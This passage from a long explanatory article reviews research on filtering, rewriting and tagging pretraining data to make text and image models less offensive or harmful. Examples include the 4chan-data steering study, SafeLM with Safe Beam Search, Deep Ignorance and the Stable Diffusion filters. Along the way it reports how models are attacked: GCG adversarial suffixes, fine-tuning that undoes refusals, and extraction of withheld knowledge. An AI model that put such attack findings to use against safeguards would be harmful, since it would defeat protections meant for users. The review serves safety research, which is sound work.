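| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

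As expected, the 4chan model was more offensive than the clean model before the researchers applied any method to reduce offensive outputs. With each method, it became less offensive than the clean model. Weak steering lowered its ToxiGen score from 49.5 to 16.3 and the clean model's from 41.4 to 36.3, and barely changed either model's loss. The score of 16.3 was also lower than those of clean models trained with NVIDIA's two labelling methods, MEDA (22.0) and INST (19.0).

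The DPO result matters more for commercial chatbots, because DPO is an ordinary training method and doesn't require finding a direction inside the model. DPO hardly changed the clean model's ToxiGen score but lowered the 4chan model's to 27.5. The gap was wider on RealToxicityPrompts, where the clean model scored 29.7 and the 4chan model 13.0. With supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model's advantage was much smaller, under two points on ToxiGen. A developer who only trains a model to imitate good answers would therefore gain very little from adding the offensive text.

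More 4chan text helped only up to a point. Under steering, the scores were lowest at 10% and rose beyond that, but stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, ToxiGen scores were 33.9 with 5% 4chan text, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%. The paper doesn't explain the reversal. It may be that a more offensive base model leaves the later methods more to suppress, which eventually outweighs the benefit of a clearer representation.

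Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance with so few requests.

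### Other explanations for the result

The models trained with 4chan text were trained on more tokens in total, about 11% more when 4chan made up 10% of the data. The researchers repeated the MMLU test, but not the steering tests, with equal token counts. Extra training is still unlikely to explain the benefit, because the added tokens did not lower the loss and the benefit shrank above 10% while the number of tokens kept growing.

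A more serious alternative explanation is that some of the benefit may come from training on more conversational text, not from the abuse. Forum posts are short, informal and argumentative, whereas C4 consists of edited web pages. Training another model on C4 plus posts from a polite forum would test this. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a similar control. Removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful from the training data of some very small models made them less biased. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences hurt general performance by as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the smaller corpus was not the cause.

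All the scores in the table come from Perspective, and nobody read the outputs to check them. This matters most under strong steering, which raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23 (a perplexity of about 14 to 25). Its text may then be partly garbled, and a classifier may score garbled text as harmless, so the score of 2.6 on ToxiGen is weak evidence that the model is polite and useful.

The comparison between the models also depends on loss. The same strength setting damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, whereas less entanglement should have the opposite effect if the settings are equivalent. It is fairer to compare the models at a similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still does much better, scoring 16.3 at a loss of 2.65 against the clean model's 28.3 at 2.72. On *RealToxicityPrompts* the advantage almost disappears, with the clean model scoring 13.3 at a loss of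 2.88 and the 4chan model 14.3 at 2.85. The probes were trained on ToxiGen statements, so if the steering used the same directions, it may have worked best on that kind of text. The advantage after DPO is not open to these objections, since the two models had nearly the same loss and the gap was larger on *RealToxicityPrompts*.

The researchers also chose the 10% model because it did best under steering on ToxiGen, one of the two tests in the table. Choosing it this way tends to exaggerate its advantage. The curve after DPO is similar, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

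The largest uncertainty is whether the results hold for larger models. The models in the experiment have one billion parameters and trained on little more than 20 billion tokens, while current models train on trillions. Ten per cent of the small corpus is about 2 billion tokens of 4chan. Ten per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be a trillion tokens, and there may not be that much 4chan-like text to collect. If the absolute amount matters instead of the share, developers of large models wouldn't need to add any. A filter that left only 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus offensive would leave 10 billion offensive tokens, five times what the best small model was trained on.

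Model size may also affect how well methods applied after pretraining work. *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, from 2022, compared models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters. Large and small models were about equally offensive after pretraining on the same corpus, but the large ones needed more training afterward to become less offensive. If the same holds for DPO, training a large model on offensive text first would be riskier than it was for Olmo-1B.

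Even if the result holds at scale, people who download the model can skip the steering, which leaves them with a model that scores 46.1 on *RealToxicityPrompts* instead of 31.2. The 4chan recipe is therefore better suited to a model that stays under its developer's control than to one that anyone can modify.

### Partial support from later studies

No one seems to have published a direct repetition of the 4chan experiment. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on text that a classifier had rated safe. For the others, they added examples of refusals and harmful text that they had rewritten with warnings, starting at different points in training. For some versions, they also added harmful text marked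 with a warning tag.

With ordinary generation, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely of the base models to complete harmful requests. Sam and colleagues consider this consistent with the 4chan result. But that model was trained without the refusals as well as without the harmful subjects, so it may have done worse because it couldn't learn from the refusals. The tests also measured compliance with harmful requests, not rudeness.

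Their probe results are closer to those of Li and colleagues. The earlier the treated harmful text appeared in training, the more easily a probe could separate safe from harmful text, especially when the treated text was tagged. Under ordinary generation, however, introducing that text 20% or 60% of the way through training produced safer models than the ones with the clearest separation. The models with the clearest separation were the safest only when the researchers used the tags to discard risky continuations. A clear internal distinction seems to help mainly when a later method uses it, which fits the finding that the 4chan model was rude before steering.

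The results of Coalson and colleagues suggest the opposite. They found no direction for toxicity in the models trained with IF-Guide, their penalty on offensive tokens, and adversarial attacks disrupted these models less easily. A model can therefore become inoffensive without a clear representation of offensiveness.

IF-Guide doesn't show that deletion works, though, because the model still trains on the offensive text and learns from the penalty. Coalson and colleagues also deleted the training examples that their initial calculations had linked most strongly to offensive outputs. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced offensiveness by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. In these experiments, as in the 4chan study, including offensive text helped when the developer had a way to use it against offensive outputs.

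### Withholding facts and withholding manners

Filtering has worked much better against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained without text related to biological weapons did no better than chance on one form of the knowledge test, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant text, the filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models that relied on post-training safeguards. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid some of those safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological weapons.

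Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts. They conclude that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge more effectively than narrower behaviours. The review is not independent confirmation, because it relies on *Deep Ignorance* for the claim about knowledge and Stephen Casper worked on both papers. They also warn that researchers don't yet fully understand how training data produces a model's abilities.

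*Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that the difference depends on whether a behavior requires precise knowledge. Such knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model that was not trained on them cannot supply it. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, does not require it. For example, a model whose training data never mentions how many steps a certain lighthouse has can only guess at the one right number, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong. There are thousands of ways to be rude, however, and a model that was never trained on an insult to a poet can still write "your poems are worthless", because its training data contains each of those words and the same pattern in "your tickets are worthless".

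The difference also affects what a filtered model can learn later. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse other questions. Probes on the filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but they struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Recognising an insult is more like the second task, because the model has already learned the words.

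Undoing a filter for offensive text is also cheaper than undoing one for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the test questions and documents it used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge cost more than $200,000 to create, and argues that attackers may have trouble finding good training text. Anyone who wants to retrain a polite model to be abusive can copy forum posts for free.

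Both kinds of filter fail when the missing material is in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about the withheld subject when given a passage containing the answer. *Deep Ignorance* therefore recommends combining filters with safeguards added after pretraining. A user seeking dangerous knowledge first has to find such a passage, but any user can write the few rude sentences that are enough to set an offensive tone.

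The contrast is easy to overstate. Filtering did make DeepMind's base models much less offensive, and the clean model in the 4chan experiment was politer than the others until the researchers intervened. But filtering has not produced a model that stays polite when users try to make it offensive. The filters also differed. *Deep Ignorance* deliberately removed more than it needed to so that little text on a narrow subject would remain, whereas C4's word list misses abuse written in ordinary words. Li and colleagues did not train a model on data filtered as strictly as DeepMind's strictest version, so they can't rule out that such a model would be both polite and hard to make offensive.

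Some offensive language also depends on knowing terms that a model has to read somewhere, such as a rare slur or a number that extremists use as a code. Filtering might keep these terms out of a model's vocabulary fairly well, but the model would then be less able to recognise them when a user writes them.

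## SafeLM: removing, rewriting and tagging harmful text in one corpus

A developer can have another model rewrite a harmful page to keep its facts and remove the abuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared rewriting, removal and a form of tagging. They trained several versions of SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text. All versions used the design of the open model SmolLM2, but they differed in how the researchers treated web pages that looked harmful.

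### Scores from 0 to 5

The researchers wrote instructions for rating a text from 0 to 5. If different parts of a text meet the criteria for different scores, the text gets the highest one.

| Score | Examples from the instructions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Respectful language, no adult themes or violence | Kept |
| 1 | Mild swearing such as "damn", casual mention of alcohol | Rewritten |
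| 2 | Minor personal insults, amateur financial advice, brief mention of political or religious beliefs | Rewritten |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, brief mention of crimes or weapons | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, strong swearing, conspiracy theories | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for crimes | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

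The scale covers much more than offensive language. A page that mentions someone's religion in passing can score 2, the same as a page with a minor insult.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of web pages for harmfulness, then used the scores to train a classifier with 137 million parameters. Most web pages are harmless, so they added 9,000 toxic examples from 4chan, ToxiGen and a collection of abusive comments to 30,000 ordinary pages. They also had Qwen 2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, score pages using the same instructions. Each page's final score was the higher of the classifier's score and Qwen's.

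The table compares these methods with a profanity checker and LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier. Recall and F1 are measured against GPT-4o-mini's scores, and F1 is averaged over the six scores.

| Method | F1 | Recall, score 1 or more | Recall, score 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | – | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| LLaMA Guard | – | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Small classifier | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
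| Higher of the two scores | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Taking the higher score raises recall but gives a lower F1 than the small classifier alone. Maini and colleagues accepted the lower F1 because they wanted as little harmful text as possible in the safest part of the corpus. When training some of their larger classifiers, they weighted errors on harmful examples 100 times as heavily as other errors.

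The combination helped less with the more harmful pages. If the two methods had made their mistakes independently, together they would have caught about 98% of pages scoring 1 or more and 85% of those scoring 3 or more. But they caught 95% and 75%, so they must often have missed the same seriously harmful pages. Some of those pages would still have received a 1 or a 2, and the researchers would have had them rewritten.

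Maini and colleagues don't report the combination's precision, but they acknowledge that it rates too many harmless pages as harmful. Some models they tried and rejected made obvious mistakes of this kind. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses that jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball sending out radiation. A small Qwen model gave kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity".

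### A rewritten page

Meta's Llama 3.1-8B rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. One of the originals is a caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It describes two Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground, and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Leftover text from the web page, such as a comment count and a sign-in prompt, follows the caption.

In the new version, a child tells a parent about an old postcard that showed "some people hanging from trees". The parent calls it a difficult and sad picture, explains that it shows a lynching, and connects lynchings with racism. The child asks why anyone would do that.

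The rewrite adds a moral explanation and drops the clutter. But the excerpt Maini and colleagues print also leaves out the city, the year and the souvenir trade, and adds trees that the original doesn't mention. The original caption wasn't abusive. Mendu and colleagues would probably have classed it as topical, and a filter using their three classes would have kept it unchanged.

The childlike style came from the prompts, which asked for formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a chat between friends, almost always for middle-school pupils. Every sentence had to be safe even out of context. Early prompts asked for a summary without explicit details, and the model left out critical information. The results improved when the researchers asked for a script that a teacher could read aloud and told the model to keep every idea.

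### Refusals, moral lessons and tags

The researchers judged pages with scores of 4 or 5 too harmful to rephrase. A model turned each page into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses, gives the reason and, where possible, suggests an alternative. A page of racist jokes, for example, could become a request for such a joke and an explanation of why the assistant won't tell one. The researchers varied the dialogues by replacing "User" and "Assistant" with names and occupations. Llama then turned the dialogues into short articles on the moral principle involved, in the style of an educational website.

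The last treatment uses a special tag that means "potentially unsafe content". The researchers inserted it only in harmful passages, in an amount equal to 5% of the passage's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%. They placed the tags at random positions, whereas conditional training puts its control tokens in front of a sentence. A model trained on such text learns to predict the tag whenever the surrounding text is harmful.

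Safe Beam Search uses that expectation when the model writes. It keeps several unfinished versions of an answer and extends each with likely next tokens. For every extended version, it calculates the probability that the tag comes next. It then drops the half with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the most likely versions from the rest. In this invented example, the model is completing "My new neighbour is" and the search keeps one version.

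| Continuation | Probability of the continuation | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| an idiot | 0.30 | 0.40 | Dropped because of the tag |
| a nightmare | 0.25 | 0.15 | Dropped because of the tag |
| a nurse | 0.20 | 0.01 | Kept |
| very quiet | 0.15 | 0.02 | Dropped as less likely |

An ordinary search would have chosen "an idiot". But this search always drops half the candidates, however safe they are, so it discards good ones when all are harmless and keeps some harmful ones when all are harmful. It also needs far more computing than ordinary generation, because the model has to look one token ahead for every candidate.

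### Results after harmless training

After pretraining, the researchers trained each version to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. All versions then refused nearly all of them. To see whether the refusals would last, they trained the models further on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. The table gives each model's attack success rate afterwards, the share of harmful requests it complied with. Each row from the third onwards adds one treatment to the row above.

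| Treatment of the corpus | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added, with Safe Beam Search | about 8% |

Complying with harmful requests is related to producing offensive output, but not the same. Some of the requests that Maini and colleagues print ask for offensive text, such as a campaign to ridicule overweight people. But a model can write a fraudulent letter in polite language, and this test wouldn't count an insult in reply to a harmless question. Maini and colleagues did not measure how often SafeLM produces offensive language, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

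The SafeLM paper describes moral education as the treatment with the largest gain, but by its own figures moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten pages. The refusal dialogues had an advantage because they gave the model practice at nearly the same task as the test.

The paper also compares the rate at three stages of training. The results suggest that the treatments made refusals only slightly more durable.

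| Version | After pretraining | After safety training | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| All treatments, ordinary generation | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| All treatments, Safe Beam Search | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The increase in the last column is smaller in percentage points for the treated models, and Maini and colleagues call it marginal. But in every version, the mathematics training reversed most of the reduction that safety training had achieved: 88% for raw text, 80% for the treated model and 72% with the search. The treatments therefore helped mainly by making the base model safer.

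Without the search, the model with tags did slightly worse (23.0%) than the version without them (20.0%), so the tags seem to have added nothing on their own. Anyone who downloads the model can skip the search. The tags also had to be in the pretraining text. When the researchers used them only in post-training, the rate after mathematics training was about 30%.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested the released SafeLM on the same four sets of harmful requests. Further training on mathematics raised SafeLM's rate of harmful responses from 0.16% to 0.80%, while the rate for the standard SmolLM2 rose from 2.58% to 14.16%. This outside test supports the claim that SafeLM is more robust. But both final rates are far below those Maini and colleagues reported, so the figures depend heavily on how researchers do the further training and testing.

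The treatments had little effect on general ability. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% for the model trained on raw text, 42.7% for the one trained on the safest text, and 42.9% for the one trained with the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. Scores on two of the tests were close to guessing, so those two could hardly have shown a loss. Shang and colleagues report a much larger gap between SafeLM and the standard SmolLM2, 27% against 48% on four tests, and suggest that safety pretraining may have caused it. Some other difference between the training runs is a more likely cause, because the raw-text model of Maini and colleagues scored only 27.4% on MMLU, a test in 57 subjects. That is about as low as SafeLM and far below SmolLM2's 49.6%.

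### Why the safest text did worse

The model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on raw text. Maini and colleagues think this is because it had never seen harmful patterns and so had not learned how to respond to them. The 4chan experiment is based on a similar idea, but the result has other possible explanations.

One possible explanation for the five-point gap is chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after trivial changes to fine-tuning. The public page for the finished model, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, lists a single random seed, and Maini and colleagues give no margin of error for the gap. The fall from 38.8% to 20.0% over three treatments is much harder to attribute to chance.

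The safest text may also have been less varied. If it rarely discussed fraud, for example, the model might not recognize a request involving fraud as one it had been trained to refuse. The model scored no lower on standard tests of general ability, which counts against a broad loss of variety, but those tests contain few questions on such subjects. Maini and colleagues did not train a model on raw text with an equal amount of harmless material removed, which would have shown whether any loss of variety has this effect.

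Removal may also have done harm because the filter deleted criticism of harmful behaviour. The scale gives points for mentioning crimes, weapons or controversial beliefs, and the classifiers favoured recall. The safest text had therefore probably lost many court reports, history pages and warnings about fraud, from which a model could learn that such behaviour is wrong and why. The later rows of the table fit this explanation well, because rewritten pages and moral lessons put such criticism back, but they also fit the explanation of Maini and colleagues. Training a model on raw text without the pages scoring 4 or 5 would help to distinguish the two explanations, since removing those pages would take out most of the abuse and leave most of the criticism.

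A model can also work out harmful answers from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. They treated a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects. They treated naming a drug that causes heart failure as harmful when someone had asked for a way to hurt a person. The researchers removed all text that went from a harmful effect to a drug, but attackers could still often get small models trained on the rest to name the drug. The models had apparently learned to reverse the statements about side effects. Rewriting the harmful text as warnings didn't solve the problem. Removing every mention of a harmful effect solved it, but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%.

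This helps explain why removal fails to make a model safe, though not why it would leave a model worse than raw text does.

Li, Tang and colleagues also criticise SafeLM's tags because random placement can put a tag before the harmful words it is supposed to mark. They instead inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every passage of up to about 100 words, so that a model learns to judge what it has just written. Their model resisted attacks better than SafeLM and needed no special search. Part of the advantage may come from its post-training, which also included the verdicts. Much of the protection disappeared when users had full control over further training.

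### Starting early, late or never

The timing experiment by Sam and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SafeLM, used these same treatments. They started the treatments at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. Each model trained only on safe text until the treatments began. The table shows which starting point produced the safest model when all the treatments, including tags, were used.

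| Test | Ordinary generation | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | Beginning |
| After safety training | 20% or 60% | Beginning |
| After mathematics training | 20% | Beginning |
| Attack with a computer-generated string of characters | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model with ordinary generation. This agrees with half of what Maini and colleagues found, that safe text alone does worse than safe text with treatments. The experiment had no model trained on raw text, so it can't confirm the other half, that training on only the safest text is worse than not filtering. It also isn't an independent replication, because it used the same treated data and model design.

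Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts before it meets the safety material. But the search relies on a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which takes longer training to build. They acknowledge that models that started on the safety material earlier also trained on more treated text. However, safety did not rise steadily with the amount of treated text, so the amount can't be the whole explanation.

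The attack tests were repeated by generating new answers from the same models, without pretraining them again, so the small differences between starting at 20% and at 60% may be chance. Starting earlier did not noticeably reduce the models' abilities. It made them slightly more willing to answer harmless requests with ordinary generation, but they refused slightly more often with the search.

### The cost of rewriting

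The rewritten pages came to about 100 billion tokens. No person had to write them, but Llama had to read the originals and generate the new versions. At two operations per parameter for each token, and assuming originals of about the same length, this takes

2 × 8 billion × 200 billion = 3.2 × 10²¹ operations.

Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens takes about 6.1 × 10²¹ operations, so the rewriting added roughly half as much computing again. Scoring may have taken more computing than the training itself, about 8.4 × 10²¹ operations if Qwen 2.5-7B read the whole corpus. Sam and colleagues report that one such training run took six to seven days on 32 H100 processors, or about 5,000 processor-hours. At the same efficiency, the rewriting would have taken around 2,600 processor-hours. The real figure is probably higher, because generating text usually uses processors less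 efficiently than training does.

These proportions look much smaller for a large model. If a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and has Llama rewrite a sixth of the corpus, rewriting adds about 1.3% to the computing for training, on top of the 3.3% already worked out for scoring with a 7-billion-parameter model. Starting the treatments 60% of the way through training could reduce the rewriting further, since only the text for the last two fifths would need treatment. As with filters, testing the treatments at that size would take more computing than applying them.

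Shang and colleagues found a way to transfer SafeLM's safety to other models. They had a standard model write answers to prompts from SafeLM's data, and trained it to bring its probabilities for each next token closer to SafeLM's. After mathematics training, a standard SmolLM2 treated this way had an attack success rate of 5.2%, compared with 14.2% for one that had received only safety post-training. The treated model also kept its general ability. The method worked less well on Llama-3-8B, a larger model of a different design, but still lowered the rate (11.9% against 16.7%). The advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared when a fifth or more of the further training data was harmful, while SafeLM itself remained much safer.

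### One model's views and style

Unlike filtering, rewriting adds model-written text to the corpus. If SafeLM trained on all the rewritten pages once, they made up about a sixth of its training text, which is a large share to come from a single small model writing mostly for children. SafeLM could pick up that model's style, such as a reassuring tone and a lesson at the end.

The choice of pages makes the problem worse, because political and religious opinions can be enough for a score of 2. Llama will therefore have rewritten some ordinary arguments about tax or abortion along with the insults. It had to pick out the sensitive ideas itself and explain why each was sensitive, and Llama models had tended to overestimate harm when the researchers tried them as classifiers. A rewrite could turn a partisan article into a neutral one, but it could also present one side's view as a danger to be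 explained to children. Maini and colleagues did not test whether SafeLM's political or moral views had shifted.

Rewriting can also remove dialect. If a classifier rates African American English as more harmful than it is, as many do, a rewriting model will probably turn those pages into standard English, even if it keeps their subject matter. A historian's quotation from a Nazi speech is also difficult to keep when every sentence has to be safe on its own, although readers may need the exact words to understand how the propaganda worked.

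A developer could avoid some of this by rewriting only pages with high scores, using several models, and asking for text for adults. People could compare a sample of rewrites with the originals and count lost or invented facts, such as the trees in the Duluth example. Maini and colleagues have published their rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, so outsiders can check them for bias.

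## Image models trained with measured shares of unsafe pictures

The experiments on text rarely changed the share of offensive material without changing something else. Longpre and colleagues made their corpus smaller by filtering it, and Li and colleagues made theirs larger by adding 4chan posts. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on models that generate pictures from written prompts. The models all had the same design, and their training corpora differed only in size and share of unsafe pictures.

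An image model learns from pictures with captions. In the usual design, developers add random noise to each picture and train the model to remove it, with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise alone and removes it step by step. A separate component, the text encoder, turns the caption or prompt into numbers. Developers usually use an encoder that has already been trained on other data.

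Two companies filtered pictures on a large scale in 2022, and both ran into side effects.

### OpenAI's filter for DALL-E 2

OpenAI used classifiers to remove graphic violence and sexual content from the hundreds of millions of captioned images in DALL-E 2's training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company built them. It began with a few hundred examples for each category. People then labelled pictures that an early classifier had flagged at a very low threshold. Most were harmless, and labelling them helped reduce false positives. To find more of the pictures the classifier missed, the company searched the training data for pictures similar to the known misses.

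OpenAI set the final threshold to favour recall, reasoning that a model can learn something later more easily than it can forget it. The filter removed about 5% of the corpus, and most of the removed pictures broke none of the company's rules.

To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus. The filtered model produced less explicit material when asked for it. But when the prompt was "a ceo", it drew almost nothing but men, while the unfiltered model had drawn more men than women. This was because the filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that women appeared in sexualised settings more often in the corpus, and that the classifiers might also be biased. Stranisci and Hardmeier later found the same pattern in word lists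 used to filter text.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting. Suppose a corpus is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. If the developer doubles the loss on every dog picture, training proceeds as though each one appeared twice, and the balance returns. For the real corpus, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each remaining picture

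weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture).

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up broad categories rather than relearn the filter's rule. With the weights, the changes in the frequency of the two words shrank to about 1% in either direction, and the model's pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered model.

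The same correction could partly work for text. C4's word list removed far more African American English than white-aligned English, and a developer could restore the balance by counting each remaining document in African American English about 1.6 times. This would not bring back the subjects and styles that the list removed, because the remaining documents contain none of the listed words.

According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sex and violence for this version and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women. An early version of the model could still produce sexual content, and OpenAI later added several safeguards, including a classifier that checks every finished picture.

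### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its users

Stability AI released version 2.0 of its image model Stable Diffusion in November 2022 for anyone to download. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company took a subset of LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned images, and removed adult content with a detector built by the collection's makers. Microsoft's page about the later version 2.1, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, gives the threshold as 0.1. The filter therefore removed even some pictures that the detector rated far more likely to be harmless than not, much as DeepMind's filtering of C4 did.

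The founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports his view that an open model should not contain both sexual images and pictures of children. His argument makes sense only if a model can combine concepts that appear separately in its training data.

Many users called the change censorship. One asked, in a message quoted by Artnet News, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" Others complained that the model no longer imitated particular artists or drew celebrities well. The filter did not cause this. Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* that those changes came from how the new version encoded its data. Stability AI had switched to a different text encoder, whose training data contained fewer artists and celebrities.

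The filter made the model worse at drawing people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data. Within weeks, the company trained the model further with a threshold of 0.98, which removes only pictures that the detector scores as almost certainly unsafe. It reported better anatomy and fewer false positives.

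Two studies measured the filter's effect. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used 4,703 prompts from a standard test and counted 796 pictures with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a fall of 48%. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) counted 376 detections for version 1.4 and 197 for version 2.1, also a fall of 48%. The studies counted differently, but the matching falls suggest that loosening the filter for version 2.1 reduced protection very little.

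*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) used a broader measure, the probability of an inappropriate picture. This fell from 0.35 to 0.29 on sexual prompts but rose from 0.39 to 0.40 over all categories, which include hate and violence, so the nudity filter evidently did nothing about the rest. The filter helped most with short prompts that mentioned a nationality and asked for nothing sexual, where the probability fell from 0.36 to 0.12. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that version 2.1 was better at avoiding sexual images when a prompt asked for them outright, but still produced some when the prompt only hinted at them.

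None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the filter, because version 2.0 also had the new text encoder. Training the model again with only one of the two changes would have taken a great deal of computation. Gandikota and colleagues put the training time for version 2.0 at 150,000 processor-hours.

### Share or number

Friedrich and colleagues could run a controlled experiment because their models were small. Most had 1.2 billion parameters, and a training run took about 120 processor-hours on average. Their corpus consisted of 7.9 million pictures made by other AI models. A classifier called LlavaGuard marked 96,000 of these, or 1.2%, as unsafe. Its nine categories include weapons, drugs and disasters as well as sexual content, nudity, violence and hate, so "unsafe" covers much more here than "offensive".

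The researchers made seven versions of the corpus. They repeated unsafe pictures to reach unsafe shares of 5% and 9.6% at full size. Each trained model generated one picture for each of 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were ordinary and 9,000 were meant to provoke unsafe pictures. The table gives the share of outputs that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

| Pictures in the corpus | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe share of the corpus | Unsafe share of outputs |
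|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| About 9 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

The first four rows show that more unsafe pictures in training lead to more unsafe outputs, but not whether the share or the number matters, since both rise together. The corpora of 8 million and 1 million pictures with a 1.2% share differ eightfold in the number of unsafe pictures, yet the models' rates of unsafe outputs, 20.6% and 21.5%, are not significantly different. The second and last rows contain the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, but the model trained on the smaller corpus had a higher rate, 26.2%. The share therefore matters rather than the number, at least above about a million pictures.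 The model trained on 100,000 pictures did worse than its share would predict, perhaps because its training pictures varied so little.

All the models trained for the same number of steps, so a model with a smaller corpus trained on each picture more often. The model in the last row trained on each unsafe picture about 26 times, and the one in the second row about three times. To check whether this repetition was the real cause, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model with a 0.6% share for twice as long, so that it processed unsafe pictures as many times as the 1.2% model did in a normal run. Its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, while the 1.2% model scored 20.0% on the same prompts. This is only one training run, but eight measurements during its second half all fell between 18.0% and 18.9%.

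The share matters because models copy the proportions in their training data, as in the example of the referee, and training longer on the same mixture doesn't change those proportions. Copying proportions can also explain why the curve flattens. Suppose a certain caption is 50 times as likely to accompany an unsafe picture as a safe one. If 1.2% of the corpus is unsafe, 38% of the pictures with that caption are unsafe. At 5% the figure is 72%, and at 9.6% it is 84%, so it has less and less room to rise.

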